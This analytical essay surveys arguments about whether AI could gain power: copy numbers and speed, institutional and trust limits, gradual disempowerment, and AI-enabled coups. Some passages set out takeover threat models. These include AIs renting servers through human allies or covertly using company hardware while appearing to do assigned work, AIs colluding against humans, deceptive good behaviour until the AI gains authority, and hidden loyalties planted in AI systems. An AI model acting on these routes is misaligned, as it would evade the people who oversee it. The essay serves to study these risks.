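Even 7 million would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. But the figure covers only tasks that AI could already do, and Epoch AI warns that OpenAI could not have taken over the jobs of 7 million people. A year later, in November 2026, Epoch AI's staff tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from their own jobs, and still none met the standard they set for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

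Unreliable AI agents need human supervisors. If each agent took just ten minutes of a person's attention a day, a hundred million agents would need two million full-time supervisors, and without them most of the agents would go unused. Karnofsky can fairly reply that human-level AI would by definition be as reliable as a skilled person, so this objection applies only to current models. But nobody knows how much computing power each copy of such an AI would need. If it had to check its work at such length that each task took ten times as many tokens, the same chips would support a tenth as many workers.

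### What software gains over an equal mind

The best-known description of AI working in great numbers comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", where the hardware used to train a model runs millions of copies of it. Each copy takes in information and acts roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, and the copies can work separately or together. He asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people have suddenly appeared, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do. He thinks a national security adviser would probably call this the most serious threat in a century, and that such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

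Amodei's geniuses are smarter than people, so his example combines the advantage of greater ability with those of number and speed. Much of the advantage would remain if the AIs had only ordinary human ability. An AI of ordinary ability that thought fifty times faster than a person would get through a 40-hour working week in 48 minutes. In a negotiation by email, it could put a week's thought into every reply and still answer within the hour. Throughput even seems to account for much of AI's edge in persuasion. But Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow the instances down. For example, an AI running a biology experiment would still have to wait for bacteria to grow.

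Running more copies and running them faster also use the same chips, so a company with a fixed supply must trade one for the other. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its hardware. These copies would do as much thinking per day as 50 million copies at human speed. They would do better than the 50 million at a long proof in which each step depends on the one before, but worse at work that splits easily into pieces, such as answering customers' letters.

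A country that wants a million more surgeons has to train each of them for years, whereas a developer trains an AI once and then pays only for the computation to run each copy. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 from a software engineer would cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5, on tasks the model can do. This difference gives companies a strong reason to run as many copies as they can find work for.

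Copies can also share what they learn with all the others. Epoch AI points out that if millions of digital workers learned from their work and shared the results, AI could pick up missing skills much faster than people do. At present, copies usually can't do this until developers retrain the model or give them access to shared notes. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo, who set out the second species argument, links this kind of sharing to cumulative culture. He writes that no single human was clever enough to threaten the chimpanzees, but millions of humans learning from each other were. In the same way, a large group of AIs could become far more capable than any of its members.

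However, having more copies does not fully make up for lower ability. Ngo also thinks that a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of one mind fit together better than two minds can. Copies also share blind spots to a greater degree than the members of a human team do, so a thousand copies checking a plan may all miss the same mistake, and a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest.

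### Why no person has taken over the world

If human-level ability were enough to take control, one might expect some human to have done it by now. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* starts from this puzzle. Many people have wanted to rule the world and some have tried, but none has succeeded. The essay covers the likely reasons and which of them would also stop an AI of roughly human ability.

| What holds a person back | Whether it would hold back a human-level AI |
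|---|---|
| Constant ambition is exhausting. | Probably not, unless its designers gave it something like fatigue. |
| Failure can mean prison or death. | Possibly. The AI might also decide that the risk was too great. |
| Anyone can die in an accident. | Not once the AI can copy itself. Until then, deleting its files is easier than killing a person. |
| People can barely inspect their own brains, let alone change them. | Less so. The AI could try out changes on copies, but it would need the skills of a machine learning engineer. |
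| Most people lack the skill or the starting resources. | Quite possibly, depending on what the AI has access to. |
| Rivals seize most opportunities first, and others gang up on anyone who gets too far ahead. | Yes. Other AIs of similar ability would probably be competing as well. |

The ability to copy itself would greatly help an AI survive accidents and improve itself, but it would not help it overcome rivals or a lack of money. If a human-level AI ran an online business, there would be no particular reason to expect it to earn more than anyone else does. The essay adds that such an AI could not survive for long without people, because somebody has to keep the power on and replace broken hard drives. To end that dependence, it would first have to learn to do all of this itself without anyone noticing.

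A commenter on the essay thinks luck matters more than any single obstacle. He doubts that even Vladimir Putin could repeat his own career. If one could rerun history a hundred times from when Putin was thirty, he might reach the top only once. The path to world power might contain a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of ending the attempt. The chance of getting past all of them is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

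or about one in 23,000. The commenter suggests that if people built a thousand ambitious AIs, one of them might succeed. By his own figures, a thousand attempts would give only about a 4% chance of a single success. With a million attempts, though, success would be almost certain. This may be the best reason to think that number matters even when each agent is no abler than a person.

The sum works only if the attempts are independent, and they would not be. Copies of one model would tend to fail at the same obstacle, and the first public failure would put everyone on guard. Billions of humans have also lived, many of them ambitious, and none has succeeded. A million separate attempts would therefore be less worrying than one attempt by a million copies working together.

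The same commenter explains why copies might be especially good at acting together. Anyone who raises an army has to train soldiers and stop them from stealing supplies, deserting or overthrowing their commander. Many would-be rulers have failed to keep their soldiers loyal. Perfectly loyal copies would remove that problem, and a leader who had only a few could put them in the key positions. However, copies of one model might not be loyal to each other or to anyone else.

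### Whether anyone could use so many copies

Critics of Karnofsky's numbers doubt that hundreds of millions of new workers would be much use in their first year. A trading firm that suddenly gained a million staff would need job descriptions, a chain of command and a way to stop people undoing each other's work. More capable AIs could supervise the others, and research may split into separate projects more easily than trading does. But the economist Phil Trammell (2026), as summarised by Epoch AI, argues that the progress of even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well their work can be divided, coordinated and recombined. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, no number of extra workers can finish the project more than ten times faster. Faster workers could shorten that tenth if the slow steps consisted of thinking rather than waiting for experiments.

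AI copies that work only through computers also can't turn a design into a product by themselves. A new drug needs trials and a regulator's approval, and a new machine needs a factory. Karnofsky expects AIs to make up for their lack of bodies by recruiting human allies and operating robots remotely. Amodei adds that people already get a great deal done through others they have never met. Both replies seem right, but they make AI's power depend on how readily people and machines follow its instructions rather than on how many copies there are.

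Another criticism is that no single group of AI copies would face an unprepared world. At 2021 prices, a training run of $10^{30}$ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, so a government might well have to pay for it. Rival governments would be racing to build their own human-level AI, and the leader might keep its monopoly for only a year or two. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AI owners gives little protection if the AIs side with each other against humans, since the total number and resources of AIs would then matter most. This holds only if AIs in rival countries would abandon their owners for each other. The race might also increase the danger, because a government in a hurry would be tempted to put its AIs in charge of weapons. Karnofsky's conclusion also hardly depends on having 300 million copies on the first day, since he expects the number to multiply afterwards.

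All copies run on hardware that belongs to someone. Even the leading developers mostly rent theirs. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI and Anthropic get virtually all of their computing capacity from cloud partners. A copy stops running when nobody supplies it with chips and electricity, so hostile AIs would need machines that people could not switch off. Karnofsky suggests that human allies might rent servers for them, or that AIs might use a company's own servers while appearing to do their assigned work.

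He thinks the danger would in many ways be greater if people cautiously ran only a few human-level AIs. Much computing power would then sit unused, and an AI that broke into enough of it could multiply with little competition. By default, however, he expects companies to run hundreds of millions of copies for profit, so AIs wouldn't need to break in anywhere to become numerous. Li and Bye are less sure this would be profitable. They think demand may not keep up with the new hardware, leaving a surplus of idle AI agents.

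## The view that power comes from tools, institutions and trust

Some writers think a mind gets its power from the tools it can use, the institutions it works in and the people who trust it. An idle AI agent, for example, has no power, however capable it is, because nobody has given it anything to do.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to spread and change society much as those did. They also think people should stop thinking of AI as a separate species. They offer their view as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation, so the limits on AI they discuss are sometimes ones that exist and sometimes ones they think people should impose.

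### Ability that rests on tools

Narayanan and Kapoor replace "intelligence" with "capability" and "power". Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to what this report calls power-to. In their account, the danger has two steps. Growing capability gives AI more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They write that people who fear superintelligence have little hope of blocking the first step and so try to give powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to grow indefinitely, but they would rather block the first step by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

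Like Chapman, Narayanan and Kapoor note that human power has grown far more than human biology has changed. They consider modern humans already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. Since every new tool adds to what its users can do, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates the point with two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from intelligence, but very little of that intelligence is his own. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and that hiring the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann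 did not make it drastically shorter. So we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to outdo such a project. This is a good argument against fearing a single AI, but a weaker one against fearing many. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would outnumber the project's staff by three thousand to one, and Grace accepts that AI systems that together surpass many people could make great progress.

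Chess is an awkward case for the argument from tools. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a person who teams up with a chess program can do little better than follow its advice. They attribute this to speed and think few real tasks resemble chess. Where a real task does need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. In many other tasks, they argue, the outcome depends so much on chance that trained people already do about as well as anyone could. They call the error that remains "irreducible error". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers have begun to test both predictions.

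Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Tic-tac-toe has none, and forks have little because they are already about 95% as good as they could be. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall but considers the question open. She also notes that success in a contest depends on being better than the opponent. Struggles for power are contests, so a low ceiling on performance would not be enough to protect people, who would also need to perform nearly as well as AI.

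### Limits outside the machine

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their central claim that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". An AI could not remove such limits by improving its own design. Before a new AI method makes much difference, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws often have to change.

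The main historical example for this view is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first generating station, factories gained little from electric power. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns also slow the development and use of AI. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, because a car's mistakes while learning can kill people.

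In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenges the driving example. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, he argues, so learning to drive does not inherently take twenty years. Self-driving cars took that long because they learned so little from each hour of experience, and better AI might learn more. He seems right about driving, but his reply works less well for drug trials, where even the fastest learner has to wait to see whether the patients recover.

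Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to extend trust gradually, letting an AI make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Other safeguards come from computer security, such as giving each system only the access it needs for its task. They predict that supervising AI will take up a growing share of human work, largely because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Extending trust gradually would expose a careless AI, but it might not expose one that behaved well until it had gained enough authority. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception a "mere engineering problem" and expect AI to help detect it.

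Grace thinks distrust would hold an AI back even if the AI were perfectly loyal. As long as people cannot check what an AI values, using it carries a risk, so an employer might prefer a slightly less able person with good tools. AI systems also cannot vote and generally don't hold property or receive wages, so the money they make goes to their owners. But Grace accepts that people might take the risk if an AI were useful enough, so distrust protects people best while AI's advantage is small.

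### Authority and the consent of others

Patel emphasises people more than tools. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many others to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because the US government gives him a great deal of authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Patel suspects that games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people about where power comes from, because their designers isolated strategic reasoning from advantages such as political office and made it decide the result.

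This explains what a president can do, but not how he became president. In the earlier equation $P=f(c,r,a,n)$, suppose that resources and the number of agents stay fixed, while authority $a$ can depend on cognitive ability $c$. Then

$$\frac{dP}{dc}=\frac{\partial P}{\partial c}+\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{da}{dc}$$

The term $\partial P/\partial c$ is how much power extra ability gives someone whose authority stays the same. The product after it is the power that people gain because their ability wins them authority. Even if Patel is right that ability does little without authority, ability could still bring a lot of power if others tend to put able people in charge. One reader of his essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person presumably could not, so $da/dc$ is not zero everywhere.

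Patel accepts that AI could gain power. He thinks a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but that training AI to write code does little to produce them. He also expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, so AI would gain power without brilliant scheming.

### AI beside markets and bureaucracies

Political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi look at power across whole societies. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they class AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as a "social technology", a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. All of these work by simplifying. A price reduces everything that went into a loaf of bread to one number, a census form reduces a family to a few categories, and a language model reduces an enormous body of writing to statistical patterns that anyone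 can query in ordinary language. Nobody could coordinate millions of people without such summaries, but every summary omits something, and some people profit from the omissions.

Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain for the whole batch to earn a better grade. They profited at the expense of the farmers, who could see that something was wrong but found it hard to explain.

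Farrell and Shalizi therefore expect AI to shift power among people, in directions that are hard to predict. China's leaders, for example, have long struggled to find out what lower officials are doing. When they judged provinces by figures such as economic growth, provincial officials doctored the figures. If the leaders had a language model report on those officials instead, the officials could order their staff to write documents that would lead the model to report on them favorably. Farrell and Shalizi do not claim to know whether the leaders or the officials would gain power.

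They also doubt that AI could simply replace a bureaucracy. The Work Projects Administration, a US agency of the Depression years, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. An optimiser needs a single measure to maximise, and there is no formula for weighing one goal against the other. Officials at every level settle such questions by constantly adjusting to each other. This is true, but the officials have no formula either. People follow their decisions because they accept the officials' right to make them. An AI might weigh the two goals just as sensibly and still lack that right until somebody gave it the job. The example is therefore better evidence that authority matters than that AI could never do an official's work.

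### Whether the intelligent rule

If authority and trust matter more than intelligence, powerful people need not be exceptionally intelligent. Sweden has unusually good data on this, because its army tested the intelligence of nearly all young men at about the age of 18, before they had careers. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, matched the scores of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with their later jobs. About 26,000 of them became chief executives. Army psychologists had also interviewed the men and scored their noncognitive ability, which includes emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The table compares the median head of a large company, one with assets of at least $1.3 billion, with the population.

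| Measure | Share of the population below the median large-company head |
|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income from work | 99.9% |

About one man in six therefore had higher cognitive ability than the median head of a large company. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5%. Adams and colleagues also found that, for every head of a large company, there were more than a hundred male managers who had better combined scores than the median large-company head but did not run a large company during the seven years of the study. They conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

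Ability explains even less of the difference in pay. Heads of large companies earned about twelve times as much as the general population, and still earned 9.7 times as much after allowing for all three traits. On a logarithmic scale, the traits account for only about 10% of the difference. Owning a firm could also make up for lower ability. Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than the heads of other companies. (About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) However, these data don't support Patel's suspicion that extreme power depends even less on intelligence than on height, since cognitive ability predicted who became a chief executive better than height did.

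Political office gives a more direct test. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) studied over 200,000 people who stood for Swedish municipal councils or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010. Roughly 50,000 of them won seats. The researchers had the army's scores for men born from 1951 to 1980 and estimates of earning ability for both sexes. Politicians did better than the people they represented on every measure of ability. The gap was smallest for losing candidates, larger for councillors, larger still for mayors, and largest for members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament were about as far above average as people in elite professions.

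Politicians also scored higher than their own brothers and sisters, so family privilege does not explain their higher scores. But scores did not always rise with power. Dal Bó and colleagues note that Swedes commonly consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, yet members of parliament scored higher. Parties also draw up the candidate lists, and they seem to promote more able people. In Sweden, then, ability helps people gain power, largely because institutions select for it.

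The economist Garett Jones notes that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Patel's explanation is that intelligence also benefits other people, since smarter societies save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire.

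Many of the national figures come from the psychologist Richard Lynn's collections, and critics have objected that some rest on small or unrepresentative samples, particularly in Africa. Schooling and good health raise test scores, so wealth may cause high scores as well as result from them. Averages also tend to correlate more strongly than individual results because luck cancels out in a large group. Patel's explanation could still be right, but the contrast between people and countries is weak evidence for it.

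### What a much larger gap might do

All these studies compare people with other people, whose abilities vary only so much. Within such a range, luck and connections can easily hide the effect of ability. Suppose that ability and power have a correlation of 0.2 among people and that a straight line describes the relation. Someone two standard deviations above average in ability would then be, on average, only

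$$0.2\times 2=0.4$$

standard deviations above average in power. Plenty of less able people would have more. But an agent 30 standard deviations above the human average would, by the same line, be 6 standard deviations above average in power. If power followed a bell curve, only about one person in a billion would be that powerful. A weak correlation among humans is therefore compatible with an enormous effect from a large enough gap.

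Nobody knows whether the line stays straight that far out. It might flatten, because there is little room for further gains or because authority matters more and more, or it might steepen. Real power also does not follow a bell curve, since there are a few presidents and billions of people who govern nobody.

Grace rejects the objection that people are too alike to show what intelligence can do. Like Vinding, she argues from chess ratings that people differ greatly in ability, and yet gifted people do not run the world. By her figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Her reply is fair as far as chess goes, but no person has ever thought fifty times as fast as everyone else or worked in a million places at once, so studies of Swedish conscripts cannot show how much power those abilities would bring.

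### Where the two sides talk past each other

Alexander accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think people have already reached the limit. He writes that the best possible forecasters would have seemed to be professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. He admits in a footnote that the limit could be anywhere, including exactly where people are now. Much as Russell did, he answers the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare by saying that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

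Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that Alexander mostly fails to address their argument. He had argued that evolution on the savannah never pushed humans to become perfect forecasters, but their case starts from the claim that biology does not set the limits of human ability. They never thought of irreducible error as fixed, and they expect better polls, training and even AI-assisted research to make people better forecasters. But they deny that forecasting resembles chess, where a huge amount of computation gives the machine a decisive advantage.

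Alexander asks whether AI can surpass the best that people have done so far, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether it can surpass people who also have AI. It could well do the first and not the second. But neither comparison shows who is in control. A person who plays every move a chess program recommends is as strong as the program, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard she has not fallen behind, although the program is making all the decisions. Her control depends more on whether she can recognise and refuse a bad recommendation.

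Alexander expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, and he thinks this would remove most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The pair barely discuss self-improvement, since a better-designed AI would still face regulators and slow experiments. Yet they concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself this way, so it seems to matter more to their case than they acknowledge.

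They disagree even about how widely AI has been adopted. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The figures probably differ so much partly because the doctors were asked different questions.

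More fundamentally, Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how quickly society as a whole changes, while Alexander thinks the boldest users matter most. He names AI companies, governments and armed forces, which already hold great power and can adopt AI before the average hospital does. In one survey he cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had also just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't answer his point about armed forces.

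The most serious difficulty for the view that power comes from institutions and trust may be that an AI working inside an institution that already has authority does not have to earn any from the public. When an AI drafts an order and a general signs it, soldiers obey because of the general's rank, and they may never learn that an AI wrote it. People still hold the power because the army can take the job away from the AI, provided that the general reads what he signs and is able to refuse.

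## The view that people would lose power without any conquest

Some writers think people could lose most of their power by handing over one task after another to AI for good reasons. A general who signs whatever an AI drafts, for example, keeps his rank but has handed over his decisions. These writers disagree about where the power would go. Those who warn of *gradual disempowerment* think humanity as a whole would lose influence, because economies, states and cultures would no longer need people. Others warn of *concentration of power*, in which power passes to the few people who control the AI. A government can gain control at its citizens' expense, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is not always zero-sum and that several parties can lose it at once. Under gradual disempowerment, even presidents and billionaires would eventually lose control, which Bales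 calls disenfranchisement.

### Why institutions serve people

Few people have any say in how a bank or a ministry operates, yet both mostly provide things that people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because economies, states and cultures need people, which has kept them roughly in line with human interests. An economy needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to carry it on. If machines come to do the same jobs better and more cheaply, the need weakens, even if no AI is seeking power.

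In the economy, people have influence through their work and their spending. Employers have to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept, and companies make what those workers will buy. When AI does a job for less, the worker loses the wage and has less to spend. Production shifts towards what the remaining buyers want, which might be chips and power stations. A manager who keeps her staff out of loyalty has higher costs than her rivals and may lose her customers to them.

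Patel predicts that automated firms will outcompete the rest, in which case people could lose power without anyone planning to take it from them. An insurer that ran on AI could settle claims overnight, copy its best AI claims handler a thousand times and charge less than its competitors. Its competitors would have to automate as well or go out of business.

States depend on people even more directly. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on the same worry, describes this dependence as a veto, because people can bring down a political order by withdrawing their contribution to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this veto. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated security forces could replace police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Politicians might also ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

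Countries funded by oil suggest what happens when a government can do without its citizens' taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the government has spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies. But Saudis cannot vote for a national parliament, so the comparison shows that people can live comfortably with very little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that it matters whether democracy comes before the oil money. The paper accordingly recommends that governments tax AI before they lose their reason to care what citizens think. But Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so Norway cannot show what happens to a democracy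 that needs neither its citizens' work nor their taxes.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, singles it out for praise in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise critical response. Until now, cultures have had to keep their members alive and productive or die out with them. The Shakers, an American religious movement that required celibacy, have dwindled to a handful of members. If AI systems produced most writing, music and conversation, a set of ideas could spread widely without doing its human audience any good.

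Kulveit and colleagues think the three systems would push each other further in the same direction. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and on winning over the public. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let them replace more workers. A state that needs wage earners less has less reason to protect them, and poorer people find it harder to organise.

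The same links could also protect people. Citizens who start out rich and well represented can pass laws that secure their incomes, then use the money to defend the laws. So people won't necessarily lose power just because the three systems affect each other. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if the pressure to automate is stronger than people's efforts to resist it. That is plausible where a company or country can fail by falling behind, but less so where nobody is competing.

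### Power for those who command the AI

Davidson worries more about people using AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even a dictator needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers to fight for him and officials to carry out his orders. AI that could do their work would remove this check, and the paper describes three ways this might happen. The head of a state or company could insist on AI workers that are loyal to him personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that a government later trusts with its weapons. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

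A coup is a seizure of power, of course, but people would be doing the seizing. The AI would only have to obey.

In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson says that power now extends beyond the person at the top because soldiers and officials can resist orders. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal ones. If a president asked for mass surveillance of doubtful legality, officials would probably question the request and carry it out slowly.

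A simple calculation shows how much difference loyal copies could make. Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 20 officials, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

If 20 copies of one AI held those posts and all responded alike, with the same 10% chance of refusing, the order would go through 90% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller, because real officials don't decide independently. Fear and courage both spread through an office. Having identical copies could also help, since an AI that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in all 20 posts, which no civil service can promise. Much therefore depends on who can change the AI's instructions.

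Dean Ball, a member of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, gives a similar warning in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), the opening post of the team's blog. The post presents his own views, not the company's official position. Like Davidson, Ball argues that rulers have always needed other people's labour and consent. If machines can supply force and data centres can supply revenue, a state may no longer need to bargain with its people. He adds that people could be losing power even while they still vote.

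Ball wants a "right balance of power" in which no small group can dominate everyone else. He rejects a world in which one company or a few control the economy. He also does not recommend spreading AI's power as widely as possible, because he thinks a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would be intolerable. His model is the US Constitution, whose framers set ambitious people against each other. The aim is sensible, but he gives no way to tell when the balance is wrong, and OpenAI is among the few companies that could upset it. Ball does say that no company can solve the problem alone.

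### A government that replaces its staff

Imagine a democratic government that replaces most of its employees over twenty years. Every step saves money or improves a service.

| What the government does | Who loses leverage | Who gains it |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts letters and decisions, and staff check them. | Job applicants, since the government hires fewer people | Ministers, who get more done on the same budget |
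| AI replaces nine clerks in ten. | Public-sector unions, whose strikes no longer stop payments | Ministers and the company that supplies the AI |
| AI replaces most senior officials. | Citizens, judges and journalists, who relied on officials to object or leak | Whoever sets the AI's instructions |
| Machines replace most police and soldiers. | Protesters, who can no longer win over the people sent to stop them | The head of government |
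| Taxes on data centres replace most income tax. | Ordinary taxpayers | The owners of the data centres |
| Ministers approve advice that they can't check or do without. | The ministers | Possibly nobody |

In every row except the last, some people gain what others lose, as Davidson fears. The last row describes what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. The ministers could still legally reject the advice, but they would have no experienced staff to tell them when it was bad.

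The number of people a government employs is a poor guide to how much leverage they have. A few hundred technicians who keep the servers working could have more leverage than a hundred thousand clerks did, because everything would stop if they walked out. The government might also keep enough trained people to take the work back from AI, which would preserve much of the staff's leverage but use up some of the savings from automation.

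### Whether owners and voters would keep control

The first objection to this view is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through A-corps, a kind of company with human owners, and considers whether this would hasten gradual disempowerment. It argues that the profits from automation will go somewhere with or without A-corps, and that the remedies are political, since people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

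Davidson argues in his critique that if people have much more money than AI systems, they will probably keep their cultural influence too. He finds it hard to see how the heads of governments and leading AI companies could lose power unless their AI was *misaligned*, meaning it had aims its makers did not intend. He therefore thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or amount to some people gaining power over others.

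The British monarchy is a weak counterexample because it did not lose its power by quietly delegating it. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Today His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but he decides neither the rates nor what happens to the money. The English aristocracy is a closer match. It owned most of the land and dominated Parliament when the Industrial Revolution began, but other people then made new fortunes in industry. Many lords stayed rich while their share of power shrank, though they lost it to other humans, who wanted it and campaigned for it.

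Davidson is probably right that obedient AI would leave somebody in charge for a time, but he may underrate how competition could stop that person from making the decisions. Suppose two rival generals each have a perfectly loyal AI that drafts their orders, and the one who reads the orders before signing them always acts an hour late. To stay in command, he has to sign them unread. His AI then makes the decisions, even though it has no aims of its own.

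Competition may also spread AI widely. If unions, courts and opposition parties had systems as good as the government's, they could use them to find and organise against government abuses. Davidson thinks AI could strengthen democracy by helping slow institutions keep up with events. But he warns that companies may keep their best systems for their own research, and that governments may restrict any system that is good at hacking. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control the most powerful AI. Rivalry among many companies would make a coup harder but do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because it also forces each company to automate.

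### What earlier automation did to popular power

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us* also raises the best-known objection from history, which is that rich countries have automated jobs for two hundred years and still have close to full employment, because people moved on to new and better-paid work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, whereas AI could learn the new jobs too. That reply is much stronger for office work than for the whole economy, since nurses, builders and electricians would keep their leverage until robots could replace them.

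In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment describes feedback that speeds the process up but ignores feedback that would slow it down, such as popular resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI in different ways, which makes a single worldwide loss of power less likely.

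He is right that people would resist, but he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. British workers won the vote and legal trade unions later in the nineteenth century, when factories, mines and railways could not operate without them. Film studios still needed writers during their 2023 strike. These successes fit the claim that people have power when others need their work, so they offer limited reassurance about a time when that work is no longer needed.

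### The missing white-collar jobs

US employment data may show AI's first effects on workers' bargaining power. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a November finding by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, which is 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than if employment had continued its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

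The researchers say employers are failing to hire these workers rather than laying them off. People who are never hired can't gain leverage by striking. People who do have office jobs also get fewer outside offers, which gives them less leverage when they ask for a raise. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, writes that tighter job markets, by contrast, let workers "demand better wages and conditions".

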